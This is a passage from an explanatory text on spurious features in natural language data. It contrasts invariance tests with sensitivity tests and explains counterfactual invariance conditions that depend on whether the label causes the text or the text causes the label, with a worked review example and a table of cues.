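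*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction between irrelevant features, such as extra punctuation, and features that affect the answer but don't determine it, such as negation. It makes sense to train a model to ignore the punctuation, but a model that ignored negation would make mistakes, even though negation alone is a misleading cue. The two kinds of feature call for different tests, which *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls invariance tests and sensitivity tests. An invariance test changes something irrelevant and checks that the prediction stays the same. Contrast sets are sensitivity tests, because most of their edits reverse the right answer.

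Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means for a model f to ignore a property z of a text X:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if the property had the value z. Nobody can observe every such alternative text, so they derive conditions that a developer can check in ordinary data. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

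A reviewer's opinion of a film causes the words of the review. If genre should not affect the prediction, predictions should be independent of genre among films with the same true rating. By contrast, the text of a product review partly determines how many readers vote it helpful. Suppose people who review books are both more cheerful and more likely to get such votes. The predictions of a model that ignores cheerfulness should then be independent of it across all reviews, not just among reviews with the same number of votes.

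Using the wrong condition can force a model to make errors. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews of comedies and 40 of 100 reviews of horror films are favourable. A model that identified every opinion correctly would meet the condition for films. If a developer instead required equal shares of favourable predictions for both genres, any model that complied would get at least 40 of the 200 reviews wrong. When the data are balanced so that both genres have the same share of favourable reviews, a perfect model meets both conditions. Meeting the right condition still doesn't prove that a model ignores the property, because the condition constrains only the overall pattern of predictions.

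The table applies the causal question to some of the cues discussed so far.

| Feature | Can changing it alone change the right answer? | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option | No | Shuffle the options in training and in tests |
| Ground behind a cow | No | Test every combination, and balance or reweight the training data |
| "Amazing" in a review | Yes | Keep the association in training, add contexts that reverse it, and test those separately |
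| Number of rules in a logic problem | Yes, because a new rule can complete a proof | Balance the answers at each number, but don't train the model to ignore added rules |

No statistic of the data can show whether a feature should matter to the task. The z-test could flag "pizza" and "amazing" equally strongly, and the causal conditions can be applied only after someone has decided what shouldn't matter. Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of a spurious correlation needs this kind of knowledge about the task.
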